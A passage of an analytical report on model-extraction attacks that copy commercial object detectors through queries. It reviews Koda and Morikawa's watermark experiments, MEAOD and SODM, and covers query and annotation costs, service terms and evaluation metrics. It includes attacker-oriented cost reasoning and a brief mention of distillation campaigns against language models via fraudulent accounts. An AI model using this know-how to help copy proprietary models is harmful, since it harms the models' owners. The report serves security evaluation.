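| Victim training | 2,501 (7,844) | 3,298 (3,699) | 2,276 (9,119) | 4,989 (29,320) |
| Substitute training | 2,259 (7,012) | 692 (768) | 450 (2,165) | 4,447 (26,808) |
| Fine-tuning | 251 (806) | 77 (87) | 50 (247) | 495 (2,915) |
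| Test | 4,952 (14,976) | 602 (683) | 699 (2,047) | 4,994 (29,921) |

VOC07 is the 2007 edition of VOC. TrafficSigns has 15 categories of traffic lights and signs, photographed for self-driving research. CityPersons sorts the people in its street scenes into five categories. CityPersons appears in the 2024 preprint, and the COCO subset appears in the version Koda and Morikawa published in 2025.

The attacker has about 0.9 query images per victim training image on VOC07 and the COCO subset, and about 0.2 on TrafficSigns and CityPersons. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting this ratio because a raw query count doesn't reflect how hard the victim's task is. In most of the classifier attacks they reviewed, the ratio was between 0.01 and 1.

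VOC07 and TrafficSigns came with splits, but Koda and Morikawa had to make their own for CityPersons. According to *Imagine the Unseen* (2024), the official split has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images, but the test annotations are not public. Koda and Morikawa used the 699 training images from five of the 18 cities (Stuttgart, Tübingen, Ulm, Weimar and Zurich) as their test set and left the other 2,276 to the victim. They gave the 500 validation images to the attacker, divided into sets of 450 and 50. Splitting by city was a good choice because the images come from video recorded while driving through each city, as *CityPersons* (2017) explains, so a random split could have put two views of the same street in different sets.

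TrafficSigns also contains road scenes, and Koda and Morikawa don't report checking it for near-duplicates. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend such a check because datasets can overlap unintentionally. If similar frames were in both the training and test sets, the victim's very high score on TrafficSigns would be partly an artifact of that overlap.

Taking the attacker's images from the victim's dataset favors the attacker, even if the victim wasn't trained on those images. Koda and Morikawa assume that the attacker can't get the victim's training data but can collect other images from the same domain. In their experiments, the attacker's images come from the same dataset as the training data, with the same kinds of scenes and cameras. Oliynyk and colleagues would class them as "original data", the most favorable of their four categories. When Koda and Morikawa queried the VOC07 victim with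 COCO images instead, the substitute's mAP50 fell from 67.38% to 39.55%.

### The models and their training

Every victim is a YOLOv8s detector, and the substitutes and the benign models use the smaller YOLOv8n. For each dataset, Koda and Morikawa trained 30 substitutes and 30 benign models with different random seeds and averaged their scores. These are the numbers of passes over the training images (epochs) in the preprint:

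| Dataset | Victim | Substitute and benign model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| TrafficSigns | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CityPersons | 150 | 100 | 100 |

A substitute and a benign model have the same architecture, images and number of training passes, and differ only in their labels. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the labels much better than comparing the substitute with the victim, which differs in network, images and labels.

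Koda and Morikawa write that they carefully tuned the number of training passes for each dataset and model to avoid overfitting. This required annotated images that the model had not trained on, but their design has no validation set, and they don't say which images they used. If they used the test set, all the scores are a little too high, and a real attacker wouldn't have that help.

### Victim, substitute and benign model

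The table gives mAP50 in percent for the three kinds of model. The substitutes here trained on the victim's unaltered answers, without the watermark.

| Dataset | Victim | Substitute | Benign model | Substitute relative to victim | Benign relative to victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 70.75 | 67.38 | 71.35 | 95.2% | 100.8% |
| TrafficSigns | 96.60 | 82.41 | 82.34 | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| CityPersons | 37.38 | 31.57 | 30.53 | 84.5% | 81.7% |
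| COCO subset | 64.82 | 52.29 | 53.09 | 80.7% | 81.9% |

The VOC07 and TrafficSigns scores are identical in the preprint and the published version.

On TrafficSigns, the substitute reached 85% of the victim's mAP50, but someone who annotated the same 692 images by hand, without querying the victim, would also reach 85%. The attack saved the work of drawing 768 boxes on TrafficSigns and 7,012 on VOC07, a saving that relative mAP doesn't measure.

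The benign model also makes it possible to split the gap between victim and substitute into two parts. If $V$, $S$ and $B$ are the scores of the victim, the substitute and the benign model, then

$$V-S=(V-B)+(B-S).$$

The first part comes from the attacker's smaller network and different images, and the second comes from using the victim's answers instead of human annotations.

| Dataset | Whole gap | Network and images | Labels |
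|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 3.37 | −0.60 | 3.97 |
| TrafficSigns | 14.19 | 14.26 | −0.07 |
| CityPersons | 5.81 | 6.85 | −1.04 |
| COCO subset | 12.53 | 11.73 | 0.80 |

The victim's labeling errors substantially reduced the substitute's performance only on VOC07. On the other three datasets, nearly all of the gap would have remained even with perfect labels.

The watermarked substitutes show roughly how much these averages vary by chance. Koda and Morikawa trained 30 of them for each of 18 watermark settings, and the settings barely affect accuracy. The 18 averages range from 67.27 to 67.51 on VOC07 and from 82.10 to 82.51 on TrafficSigns. The difference of 0.07 on TrafficSigns is therefore noise, while those of 3.97 on VOC07 and 1.04 on CityPersons are too large to be noise. However, each dataset has only one victim and one set of attacker's images, and the 30 seeds don't show how much the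 results would vary with others.

### When the victim's answers match human annotations

On CityPersons, the victim's answers surprisingly trained slightly better detectors than human annotations did, even though the victim itself is poor. It returned about 1,800 boxes for the 450 CityPersons images, where annotators had drawn 2,165. On VOC07 it returned about 6,400, compared with 7,012, and on TrafficSigns about 810, compared with 768. Koda and Morikawa don't list the number of boxes returned, so the victim's totals here are estimates based on the counts and percentages they give for the watermark.

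The size of the victim's training set seems to matter more than missing boxes, which should have hurt CityPersons most if they were the main problem. Training on the victim's answers worked as well as training on human annotations, or better, on CityPersons and TrafficSigns, where the victim had learned from about five times as many images as the attacker had. It worked worse on VOC07 and the COCO subset, where the two had about the same number. This may be because a victim with much more data can pass on some of what it learned from images the attacker never had. It may also apply the categories more consistently than people do, which would help a small network with only 450 images to learn from. Four datasets are too few to confirm either explanation.

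The test annotations may also favor the benign model. Annotators have habits, such as how tightly they draw a box or whether they mark a half-hidden chair, and a model trained on their annotations learns those habits too. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) compares a detector trained on COCO's original annotations with one trained on a software-corrected version. The detector trained on the original annotations had a higher average precision on COCO's own validation set (0.453 against 0.433), but a lower one on two independently annotated sets (0.447 against 0.457, and 0.288 against 0.302). *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) adds independently annotated test sets for the same reason. This effect could account for some of the 3.97 points on VOC07, although the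 victim also learned from VOC annotations and would have picked up many of the same habits.

### Why the gaps to the victim differ

An attacker with more images relative to the victim doesn't always get a closer copy. In the preprint, VOC07 has the highest ratio of attacker's to victim's images, 0.9, and the highest relative mAP. But the COCO subset in the published version has almost the same ratio and the lowest relative mAP of all four datasets.

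Network size probably explains much of the gap on COCO. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) compared small detectors trained on labels generated by other models with detectors trained on human labels. Moving from YOLO11n with human labels to the larger YOLO11s with machine labels raised mAP by 9–11% on COCO and by 2–5% on VOC. If YOLOv8 behaves similarly, Koda and Morikawa's attacker lost more accuracy on COCO by choosing the smaller network than by relying on the victim's labels. An attacker who wanted the best copy could have trained a YOLOv8s instead.

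The effects of network size and data cannot be separated on TrafficSigns, because the benign model was trained on 692 images and the victim on 3,298, and no YOLOv8s was trained on the smaller set.

The VOC07 victim may be weaker than it should be. It has a larger network than the benign model and slightly more training images, but it scored 0.60 lower. It also trained for 200 epochs, compared with 30 for the benign model, so it may have overfitted. A better victim could have raised or lowered the substitute's relative mAP of 95.2%. If the victim had scored 75% and the substitute had stayed the same, the relative mAP would be 90%, but the victim's better predictions would probably have improved the substitute too.

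The victim for the COCO subset probably started from the public COCO weights for YOLOv8, because an mAP50 of almost 65% on 80 categories would be remarkable for a network that had seen fewer than 5,000 images. The substitutes probably started from those weights too. The test images come from COCO minitrain, a selection from COCO's training images, so the networks may have trained on them, with human annotations, before the experiment began. A YOLOv8n with the public weights can also detect all 80 categories before the attacker sends any queries. Its score without further training would have been a useful control, since it might be close to the substitute's 52.29%.

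### How many of the victim's boxes the substitute repeats

None of these scores measures agreement, but the preprint contains figures that come close to it. To check for the watermark, Koda and Morikawa matched the substitute's boxes with the victim's on selected images. They counted a match when both models gave the same category and the boxes had an IoU above 0.7. They also list the number of objects in those images. On TrafficSigns that number is 3,822, more than the 3,699 that annotators had marked in the same images, so it apparently counts the victim's own detections. Dividing the matches by it gives the share of the victim's boxes that an average unwatermarked substitute repeated:

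| Dataset | Images | Victim's boxes | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 365 | 1,244 | 1,018 | 82% |
| TrafficSigns | 3,298 | 3,822 | 3,220 | 84% |
| CityPersons | 324 | 2,648 | 1,385 | 52% |

The CityPersons substitute reached 84.5% of the victim's mAP50 but reproduced only about half of its boxes, so the two measures can evidently differ widely.

The 52% probably understates the agreement on ordinary images. The CityPersons selection comes from the victim's training images, where the victim detects objects it would miss in unfamiliar images. The victim also outputs about eight boxes per image in this selection, twice the number of annotated objects in an average training image, and crowds are hard for detectors. On VOC07, the share depends heavily on which images are selected, and it was 64% for a smaller group of 59 images.

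Koda and Morikawa didn't publish the same counts for the benign models. If a benign model also repeated half of the victim's boxes on CityPersons, the substitute would have learned only how to detect people and nothing specific to the victim.

### What fine-tuning on 50 to 251 images can change

For the fine-tuning test, Koda and Morikawa started from watermarked substitutes. In the published version, these had an mAP50 of 67.42% on VOC07, 82.31% on TrafficSigns and 52.16% on the COCO subset. They fine-tuned the substitutes on the human-annotated tenth with a learning rate of 0.0001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, and they kept it small to preserve what the substitutes had learned from the victim.

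Neither version of the paper lists the mAP50 of the fine-tuned models in a table. Koda and Morikawa plot the fine-tuning results and conclude that the watermark is difficult to remove this way "as long as the finetuned model retains the OD [object detection] capability". The condition suggests that fine-tuning can damage a substitute, but we can't tell from it how large the damage or any improvement would be. Other researchers could measure this, since the code and trained weights are public as *Source code for "Bounding-box Watermarking"* (2025).

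A small set of correct annotations should be best at fixing systematic errors. If a victim's boxes are all correctly centered but 20% too wide and 20% too tall, each has an IoU of 1 / (1.2 × 1.2), or about 0.69, with the correct box. The same correction works for every object, so the substitute could learn it from a few dozen examples. But mAP50 would hardly change, because an IoU of 0.69 already counts as correct. An evaluation of fine-tuning should therefore include mAP50:95, which Koda and Morikawa don't report.

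Rare categories are much harder to improve. The TrafficSigns fine-tuning set has 87 objects in 15 categories, fewer than six per category on average. The attacker's share of VOC07 has about 980 images with people and 48 with sheep, so a random tenth would have about 98 with people and five with sheep. A detector won't learn much about sheep from five images, especially if they all show similar fields.

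On CityPersons, the substitute goes through the same 50 street scenes 100 times, so it could memorize particular people and backgrounds and become less accurate on other images. The low learning rate limits this but doesn't rule it out. To stop training when accuracy on other images begins to fall, an attacker would need more annotated images. Setting aside ten of the 50 for this purpose would leave only 40 for training.

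The benign models give some idea of where fine-tuning could help. On VOC07, human annotations of all the substitute-training images would have added 3.97 points, so annotating a tenth as many images might recover part of that gain. On TrafficSigns, the victim's answers were already as good as human annotations, so any improvement would have to come mainly from the 77 additional images. On CityPersons, the victim's answers were better, so fine-tuning on human annotations could well lower the score.

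Research on cheaper annotation suggests that combining a few human labels with many automatic ones can work. *MonoSOWA* (2025) trained detectors that estimate the three-dimensional position of objects from a single camera, first on automatic labels and then on a fraction of the human ones, and reports that this saved annotation costs. *Bounding Box Label Propagation for Re-Annotation of Document Layout Analysis Datasets* (2026) had people annotate 10% of the pages in collections of documents and generated labels for the rest. On the DocBank collection, the resulting detector reached an mAP of 67.1%, which was 5.9 points above the study's lower baseline and 8.4 points below a detector trained only on human labels. The method therefore closed about 41% of the gap. On another collection, it closed about half of a much smaller gap. Unlike *MonoSOWA*, this study included human labels in the training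 set from the start. The order matters for an attacker because a substitute trained on the correct labels last may forget some of what it learned from the victim.

Koda and Morikawa chose their settings to test a watermark. Someone trying to build the best copy would have compared several learning rates and fine-tuning set sizes.

### An experiment that varies the split

A single division into 90% and 10% doesn't show whether 10% is a good choice. An attacker who annotates 251 images might do nearly as well with 50, or might gain enough from the first 251 to make annotating another 250 worthwhile. Results with sets this small also depend on chance, since another random draw of 50 street scenes might contain twice as many cyclists. And because the fine-tuning images are new to the substitute, any improvement reflects both the correct labels and the additional images.

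VOC07 would be a convenient dataset for a better test. The attacker has 2,510 images in total, and the share with human annotations could be 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, or from 25 to 1,255 images. The victim would label the rest. For each share, the researchers would train four detectors:

- a substitute trained on the victim's answers and then fine-tuned on the human annotations
- the same substitute fine-tuned on the same images, but with the victim's answers as labels
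- a detector trained on both kinds of labels together from the start
- a detector trained only on the human annotations, without the victim

The difference between the first two would isolate the value of correct labels. The third would test whether fine-tuning is better than mixing the labels. Five random draws per share and three seeds per draw would require 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 360 models, fewer than the 540 watermarked substitutes that Koda and Morikawa trained on VOC07 alone.

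The researchers would also need a validation set, separate from the test images, to choose the number of training passes. Oliynyk and colleagues advise counting validation images in the query budget if the victim labels them. All four detectors should start from the same weights, ideally pretrained on images that don't show VOC's categories, so that the substitute can't already detect those categories.

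The detector without the victim would be the most informative for an owner judging the risk. Its score rises with the number of human-annotated images, and the number at which it matches the plain substitute shows how much annotation work the victim's answers replace. On TrafficSigns that number is already known to be close to 692, because 692 images with human annotations and the same 692 with the victim's answers produced almost equally accurate detectors. On VOC07 it must be lower than 2,259, and on CityPersons it is probably higher than 450.

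## What a copy costs in queries, time and money

The victim model's outputs save the attacker annotation work, so the attack is worthwhile only if getting them takes less time and money than annotating the data would. The attacker has to send queries, use computing time and pay service fees, and usually has to break a contract as well.

### What extra queries add

Li and colleagues ran MEAOD with YOLOv5 on budgets from 5,000 to 25,000 queries, in steps of 5,000. At every budget, 60% of the images came from the attacker's pool and 40% from the web. Relative mAP50 rose with the budget and leveled off at about 86%. At 10,000 queries it was 80.5% on nuImages and 71.3% on COCO. If the 86% is for nuImages, where the substitute scored higher, going from 10,000 to 25,000 queries added only about 5.5 percentage points, or 0.04 in mAP50.

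Li and colleagues observe that the gains shrink as the query set takes up more of the attacker's collection. That fits COCO, where 25,000 queries include 15,000 images from a pool that probably holds 16,551, leaving almost none to choose from. It fits nuImages less well, because even the largest budget there covers only 27% of the attacker's 93,690 images.

Part of the slowdown occurs because MEAOD sends the most uncertain images first, so the later ones should be less useful. New images also repeat what earlier ones contained. Suppose one driving photograph in 100 shows a bus at night and one in 10,000 shows a horse. A random 10,000 images would contain about 100 night buses and one horse, and 25,000 would contain about 250 night buses and two or three horses. The extra buses would mostly look like the first 100, and three horses would still be too few to learn from.

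Other limits remain however many images the attacker sends. If the victim always misses cyclists at night, its additional answers will repeat the mistake. The attacker's images also come from different cameras and roads than the test images, and adding more from the same pool doesn't change that. But some of the gap may be due to a shortage of data, since the nuImages victim was trained on 60,655 images, about six times as many as an attacker with 10,000 queries has.

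Zhang and colleagues found that a larger query set only sometimes gives a better substitute. In SODM, a RetinaNet substitute did no better with 13,964 images than with 9,155. The largest set, with 18,626 images, was best for the other two architectures, but it raised mAP50 over the 9,155-image set by only 0.005 for Faster R-CNN and 0.016 for SSD.

This is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it looks, because the extra images in SODM are mostly other versions of the same pictures. Adding the original of an adversarial picture gives the substitute the same objects in the same places again. MEAOD's larger budgets add different photographs, which is probably why they kept helping for longer. SODM also trains for 15 passes regardless of the number of images, so doubling the images doubles the training steps. The small gains for Faster R-CNN and SSD could therefore come from longer training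 rather than from the extra images.

### Copying only some of the categories

An attacker may want only some of the categories the victim detects. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car developer who cares about pedestrians but not animals. They sorted the nuImages categories by frequency and copied only the most common ones. Their YOLOv5 substitute was more accurate on this smaller task, both when the victim was YOLOv5 and when it was YOLOv7. They conclude that ignoring inessential categories improves the copy and lowers the cost.

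The accuracy part of that conclusion needs some care, because dropping the hard categories raises the average even if the substitute doesn't improve. Suppose a victim has an average precision of 0.80 on four common categories and 0.65 on six rare ones, and a substitute has 0.75 and 0.45. Over all ten categories, the victim's mAP is 0.71 and the substitute's is 0.57, a relative mAP of 80%. Over the four common ones alone, the relative mAP is 0.75 / 0.80, or 94%. To show a real improvement, one would have to compare the substitute's precision on pedestrians after copying four categories and after copying all ten, at the same budget.

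MEAOD uses 40% of its queries on web images for rare categories. An attacker who doesn't want those categories can skip that stage, which frees 4,000 queries in a budget of 10,000.

### Training time

Li and colleagues measured training time on two RTX 3090 Ti cards, which are consumer graphics cards. These are the figures for nuImages, in hours:

| Architecture | Victim | Substitute | Substitute's share |
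|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 80.5 | 27.8 | 35% |
| YOLOv7 | 99.3 | 26.9 | 27% |
| YOLOv3 | 87.7 | 28.1 | 32% |
| Fast R-CNN | 126.5 | 27.6 | 22% |

The substitutes' times hardly vary, although the victims' do. The architecture in each row probably describes only the victim, since Li and colleagues never used Fast R-CNN for a substitute. If every substitute had the same architecture, we would expect their times to be similar.

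The saving in training time is also smaller than the reduction in images would suggest. A YOLOv5 substitute with 10,000 images needs 28 hours, but would need only about 13 if training time were proportional to the number of images. The difference may arise because MEAOD retrains the substitute after each round of queries.

The table leaves out most of what the attacker has to do before training. The pool of 93,690 images is larger than the victim's training set. Li and colleagues could use BDD100K, which anyone can download, but an attacker without such a dataset would have to record the images. A car that yields one usable photograph every ten seconds would have to drive for 260 hours to fill the pool. By comparison, 10,000 queries at one image per second take less than three hours.

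For the victim, the table leaves out the annotation of 60,655 images and any failed training runs before the final one. Computing time is a small part of what a detector costs to develop, so comparing training hours is a poor way to estimate how much an attacker saves.

### What 10,000 images cost

Label detection in Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, costs $1 per 1,000 images for the first million images in a month, according to Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Rekognition pricing*. Google's object localization cost $2.25 per 1,000 images in September 2025, after 1,000 free images each month, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*.

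Prices for human annotation are harder to determine. Wring's *SageMaker Ground Truth* (2026), a company's guide to Amazon's annotation service, lists bounding boxes at $0.036 per object. Ground Truth often uses "object" for one item of data, such as a whole image, so this could be a price per image rather than per box. The table gives the cost under both readings, assuming 3.1 objects per image for VOC and 6.0 for COCO, the averages in the sets that Koda and Morikawa gave their attacker.

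| Who draws the boxes | Calculation | Cost of 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Rekognition | 10,000 × $0.001 | $10 |
| Google Cloud | 9,000 × $0.00225 | $20.25 |
| People, at a price per image | 10,000 × $0.036 | $360 |
| People, at a price per box, images like VOC | 31,000 × $0.036 | $1,116 |
| People, at a price per box, images like COCO | 60,000 × $0.036 | $2,160 |

Human annotation costs between 18 and 216 times as much as the services, though the comparison is rough. Annotation projects often pay several people to check the same image, which raises the price, but Wring reports that active learning can cut labeling costs by up to 70%. Ground Truth no longer accepts new customers, as AWS's *Getting started* notes, so its price only indicates the general level. Rekognition returns boxes only for some common objects and applies its other labels to the whole image, so its answers would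 be less complete than a human annotator's.

A new customer might not pay for the queries at all, because AWS offers up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 images at Rekognition's listed price. Even without credits, going from 10,000 to 25,000 queries would add only $15, and the 28,248 queries that SODM's published algorithm needs would cost about $28. Cost therefore doesn't explain why these papers use so few queries. An attacker has more reason to fear that the owner will notice the traffic.

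Fees start to matter only for attacks that train an image generator from scratch against the victim. Truong and colleagues needed 20 million queries to copy a classifier of tiny images. With volume discounts, that many queries would cost $13,200 at AWS and about $33,700 at Google Cloud, far more than paying people to annotate 10,000 photographs.

The saving on everyday objects is proportionally large but amounts to only one or two thousand dollars. That would pay for perhaps a week of an engineer's time, and setting up the attack could easily take longer. Computing costs are also low for someone who trains a detector without copying one. AWS charges $1 per training hour for custom detection models and reports that 90% of them need less than 24 hours.

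### What the terms forbid

A customer who builds a substitute from Rekognition's answers would break the AWS service terms, which were updated in May 2026. Under these terms, the output is the customer's own content, but customers may not generate it "for the express purpose of training an AI model or service" unless the service permits this. A separate clause forbids attempts to extract or derive a model, its parameters or its weights.

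The first clause matters more for this attack. A customer might argue that a substitute wasn't "extracted" because it contains none of the victim's parameters, but couldn't say the same about collecting the boxes for training. The clause also covers people who aren't competitors, such as a farmer who uses Rekognition to label photographs of cows for a private detector.

General-purpose AI models that accept images can also draw bounding boxes, and their providers set similar limits. Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* forbid customers from using the service to train competing AI models without Anthropic's express approval.

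Terms like these give the provider grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't stop anyone from sending images. They deter an anonymous attacker less than a company with a product to sell, which has more to lose from a lawsuit than it saves on annotation.

### When a free detector is good enough

Many detectors are free to download with trained weights, including versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's 80 categories. Others, such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, accept category names as text, so a user can type "traffic cone" and get boxes around traffic cones without training the detector on a dataset of cones.

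Such a model can take the victim's place in the whole procedure. The developer runs it on a folder of photographs, stores its boxes as pseudo-labels and trains a smaller, faster detector on them. The small detectors in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* learned from machine-generated labels in much the same way. This needs no queries to a commercial service, and the developer can run it on a million images without anyone noticing or objecting. (Some free models do have license conditions on commercial use.)

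The victims in *MEAOD* and *SODM* detect everyday objects and road users, so they are among the detectors least worth stealing. A partial copy that handles only the frequent categories would also be of little use, since in a driving dataset those are mostly cars and people, which free detectors already handle well. The rare categories would be more useful to an attacker, but they are the hardest to copy.

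The attack makes more sense when free models do badly and annotation requires an expert. The saving per image is the number of objects times the price of a human-drawn box, minus the price of a query. Suppose an engineer charges $5 to mark a crack in a turbine blade, each image shows one crack, and the specialized service charges $0.50 per image. For 10,000 images, the attacker would save $45,000. At these invented prices, the saving depends much more on the cost of expert labels than on the service's fee.

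The attacker still needs 10,000 suitable photographs, which an outsider would struggle to get. The most likely attacker of a specialized detector may therefore be an existing customer, such as a turbine operator, who has the right images and already sends the service thousands of queries for legitimate reasons.

If an attacker wants to fool a particular detector, a free model is a poorer replacement because it won't make the same mistakes as that detector. It might still be worth trying first, since adversarial examples made for one detector sometimes work on another, as SODM assumes.

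### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no public record of anyone stealing a commercial object detector through queries. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues cite a case, and both groups attacked detectors they had trained themselves. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief has no reason to announce it and an owner who receives 10,000 ordinary photographs from a paying customer may never suspect anything.

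Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy language models in which three Chinese laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the three also targeted computer vision. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of the same practice in a joint advisory.

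## Comparing copies across datasets and papers

The table lists the main results of the published attacks, which differ in their victims, images, query budgets and test sets. "Plain copying" is the attack that Koda and Morikawa ran to test their watermark, which used no method for selecting images or repairing labels. The figures are for substitutes trained on the victim's unaltered answers.

| Attack | Victim and its mAP50 | Query images | Queries | Test set | Substitute's mAP50 | Relative mAP |
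|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAOD | YOLOv5, 0.641 | VOC and web | 10,000 | COCO, 20 categories | 0.457 | 71.3% |
| MEAOD | Fast R-CNN, 0.554 | VOC and web | 10,000 | COCO, 20 categories | 0.447 | 80.7% |
| MEAOD | YOLOv5, 0.719 | BDD100K and web | 10,000 | nuImages, 10 categories | 0.579 | 80.5% |
| Knockoff Nets | RetinaNet, 0.769 | Public dataset | 35,780 | VOC 2012 | 0.207 | 27% |
| Imitated Detectors | RetinaNet, 0.769 | 25% public dataset | 12,000 | VOC 2012 | 0.612 | 80% |
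| SODM | RetinaNet, 0.769 | Stable Diffusion | 8,993 | VOC 2012 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Plain copying | YOLOv8s, 0.708 | VOC07 | 2,259 | VOC07 | 0.674 | 95.2% |
| Plain copying | YOLOv8s, 0.708 | COCO subset | not given | VOC07 | 0.396 | 55.9% |
| Plain copying | YOLOv8s, 0.966 | TrafficSigns | 692 | TrafficSigns | 0.824 | 85.3% |
| Plain copying | YOLOv8s, 0.374 | CityPersons | 450 | CityPersons | 0.316 | 84.5% |
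| Plain copying | YOLOv8s, 0.648 | COCO subset | 4,447 | COCO subset | 0.523 | 80.7% |

OD-Copycat has no row because the summary of Leao's dissertation gives only a ratio, "over 83%", with no dataset or query count. The abstract of *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* gives no accuracy figures.

Plain copying on VOC07 ranks first by the last column, although it is ordinary detector training on images from the victim's own dataset. The same procedure against the same victim ranks second to last when it uses photographs from another dataset.

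### A weaker victim gives a better ratio

Dividing a copy's mAP by its victim's can give a less accurate copy a higher score. On COCO, MEAOD's copy of Fast R-CNN has a slightly lower mAP than its copy of YOLOv5 (0.447 against 0.457), but a higher relative mAP (80.7% against 71.3%), because Fast R-CNN was the weaker victim.

Li and colleagues tested six victim-substitute pairs on COCO. The best victim's mAP50 is 26% higher than the worst victim's, while the substitutes differ by at most 8%. Relative mAP ranges from 64.9% to 80.7%, and most of that variation comes from the victims.

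The ratio also exaggerates small losses when the victim's score is low. On VOC07, the substitute scored 3.37 percentage points below the victim's 70.75%, or 95% of the victim's score. The same gap on CityPersons, where the victim scored 37.38%, would have left the substitute with 91%.

When all the attacks have the same victim, dividing each copy's score by the victim's adds no information. Zhang and colleagues report improvements over earlier attacks of 10% in accuracy and 13% in fidelity. SODM's mAP50 is 0.104 higher than that of Imitated Detectors, and 0.104 divided by the victim's 0.769 is 0.135, so both percentages describe the same improvement.

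A detector can have a relative mAP near 100% without being a copy. Koda and Morikawa's control detector for VOC07 never used the victim's answers, yet its relative mAP is 100.8%. An owner who wants to know how useful a stolen detector would be can learn more from the substitute's own mAP on a realistic test set.

### Loose boxes pass at IoU 0.5

How much a threshold forgives is easy to work out for a box that has the right size but has slipped sideways. If it has slipped by a share $s$ of its width, the two boxes have $1-s$ of a box in common and together cover $1+s$, so

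$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to $s=1/3$ and an IoU of 0.75 to $s=1/7$. For a car 140 pixels wide, a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by about 47 pixels and still count as correct at 0.5, but by only 20 pixels at 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues report scores at both thresholds for their victim and their substitutes. Both SODM substitutes in the table were trained on the same 8,993 images. The last column gives each detector's mAP at 0.75 divided by its mAP50.

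| Detector | Relative mAP at IoU 0.5 | Relative mAP at IoU 0.75 | Share of its own mAP50 kept at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (RetinaNet) | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| SODM, RetinaNet | 95% | 90% | 72% |
| SODM, Faster R-CNN | 93% | 80% | 65% |
| Imitated Detectors, Faster R-CNN | 80% | 65% | 61% |
| Knockoff Nets, Faster R-CNN | 27% | 5% | 15% |

The Faster R-CNN trained by SODM is almost as good as the victim at finding objects but clearly worse at placing boxes around them. The RetinaNet substitute learned to place boxes much better from the same victim outputs, so those outputs were not the main obstacle. The two substitutes' mAP scores differ by only 0.011 at IoU 0.5 but by 0.060 at IoU 0.75, so comparing them on mAP50 alone would make the choice between them seem unimportant.

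Some loss at strict thresholds is likely with any architecture, because the substitute's errors can add to the victim's. Suppose the victim places a box 8% of its width too far to the right, and the substitute places its own box another 8% to the right of that. The victim's box has an IoU of 0.85 with the correct box, and so does the substitute's with the victim's. But the substitute is 16% off the correct box, which gives an IoU of 0.72, and it fails at 0.75. (Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.)

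The threshold also affects how much the victim's architecture seems to matter. In MEAOD's tests with YOLOv5 and YOLOv7, substitutes that shared the victim's architecture averaged 0.012 higher mAP50 on COCO than those that didn't, and 0.007 higher on nuImages. Their advantage in mAP50:95 was 0.014 on COCO and 0.029 on nuImages. For the YOLOv7 victim on nuImages, the YOLOv5 substitute had a higher mAP50 than the YOLOv7 substitute (0.576 against 0.554) but a lower mAP50:95 (0.345 against 0.389). These are single runs, so the evidence is weak, but knowing the architecture may help an attacker more with placing boxes than with finding objects.

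Comparing the two measures can also reveal misprints. For a YOLOv5 copy of YOLOv3 on COCO, Li and colleagues list adapted CloudLeak with an mAP50 of 0.391 and an mAP50:95 of 0.318. The second figure is probably a misprint for 0.218. As printed, it is 81% of the mAP50, compared with 55% for random choice and 61% for MEAOD on the same pair of models, while 0.218 would be 56%. The printed figure would also be the only result in their two main tables where CloudLeak beats MEAOD.

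### What the dataset contributes

All six pairs of victim and substitute in *MEAOD* have a higher relative mAP on nuImages than on COCO, with averages of 76% and 69%. The attack and the budget were the same, so the 7-point difference comes from changing the dataset. For comparison, MEAOD's total advantage over random choice on COCO was 9 points with YOLOv5.

Part of the difference may come from the categories. Li and colleagues merged 23 nuImages categories into ten but kept 20 for COCO. If a dataset separates articulated buses from ordinary ones, a detector that confuses them loses precision in both categories. Merging the categories removes that error. This helps the victim too, but it probably helps the substitute more if the substitute confuses similar categories more often. The pool of driving images was also much larger than VOC, and the experiments can't separate the effect of its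 size from the effect of merging categories.

The number of categories alone is a poor guide to difficulty. CityPersons has five and VOC07 has 20, yet the CityPersons victim scored about half as high. All five CityPersons categories are kinds of people, while VOC's categories mostly look very different from one another. If a detector puts a perfect box around a cyclist but labels it "pedestrian", the error counts as both a missed object and a false detection. Crowding doesn't explain the difference in scores, since both test sets have about three annotated objects per image.

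#### Object size

COCO's scoring rules call an object small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels and large if it covers more than 96 × 96. Zhang and colleagues give mAP50:95 for each size. Dividing by the victim's scores gives these ratios for three substitutes trained on the same 8,993 images:

| Substitute | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 101% | 94% | 89% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 92% | 78% |
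| SSD | 25% | 47% | 71% |

A single relative mAP depends on the mix of object sizes in the test images. On distant traffic signs, the Faster R-CNN might look like a perfect copy and the SSD like a failure, but the two would look similar on close-up photographs.

Researchers sometimes change that mix. Koda and Morikawa removed the labels for objects less than 12 pixels wide or high from TrafficSigns, and less than 15 pixels from their COCO subset, because people can't recognize objects that small. This probably raises the scores of all the detectors. But the objects are still in the pictures, so detecting a 10-pixel traffic light could count as a false positive unless the scoring software ignores boxes of that size.

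#### Distance between the query images and the victim's data

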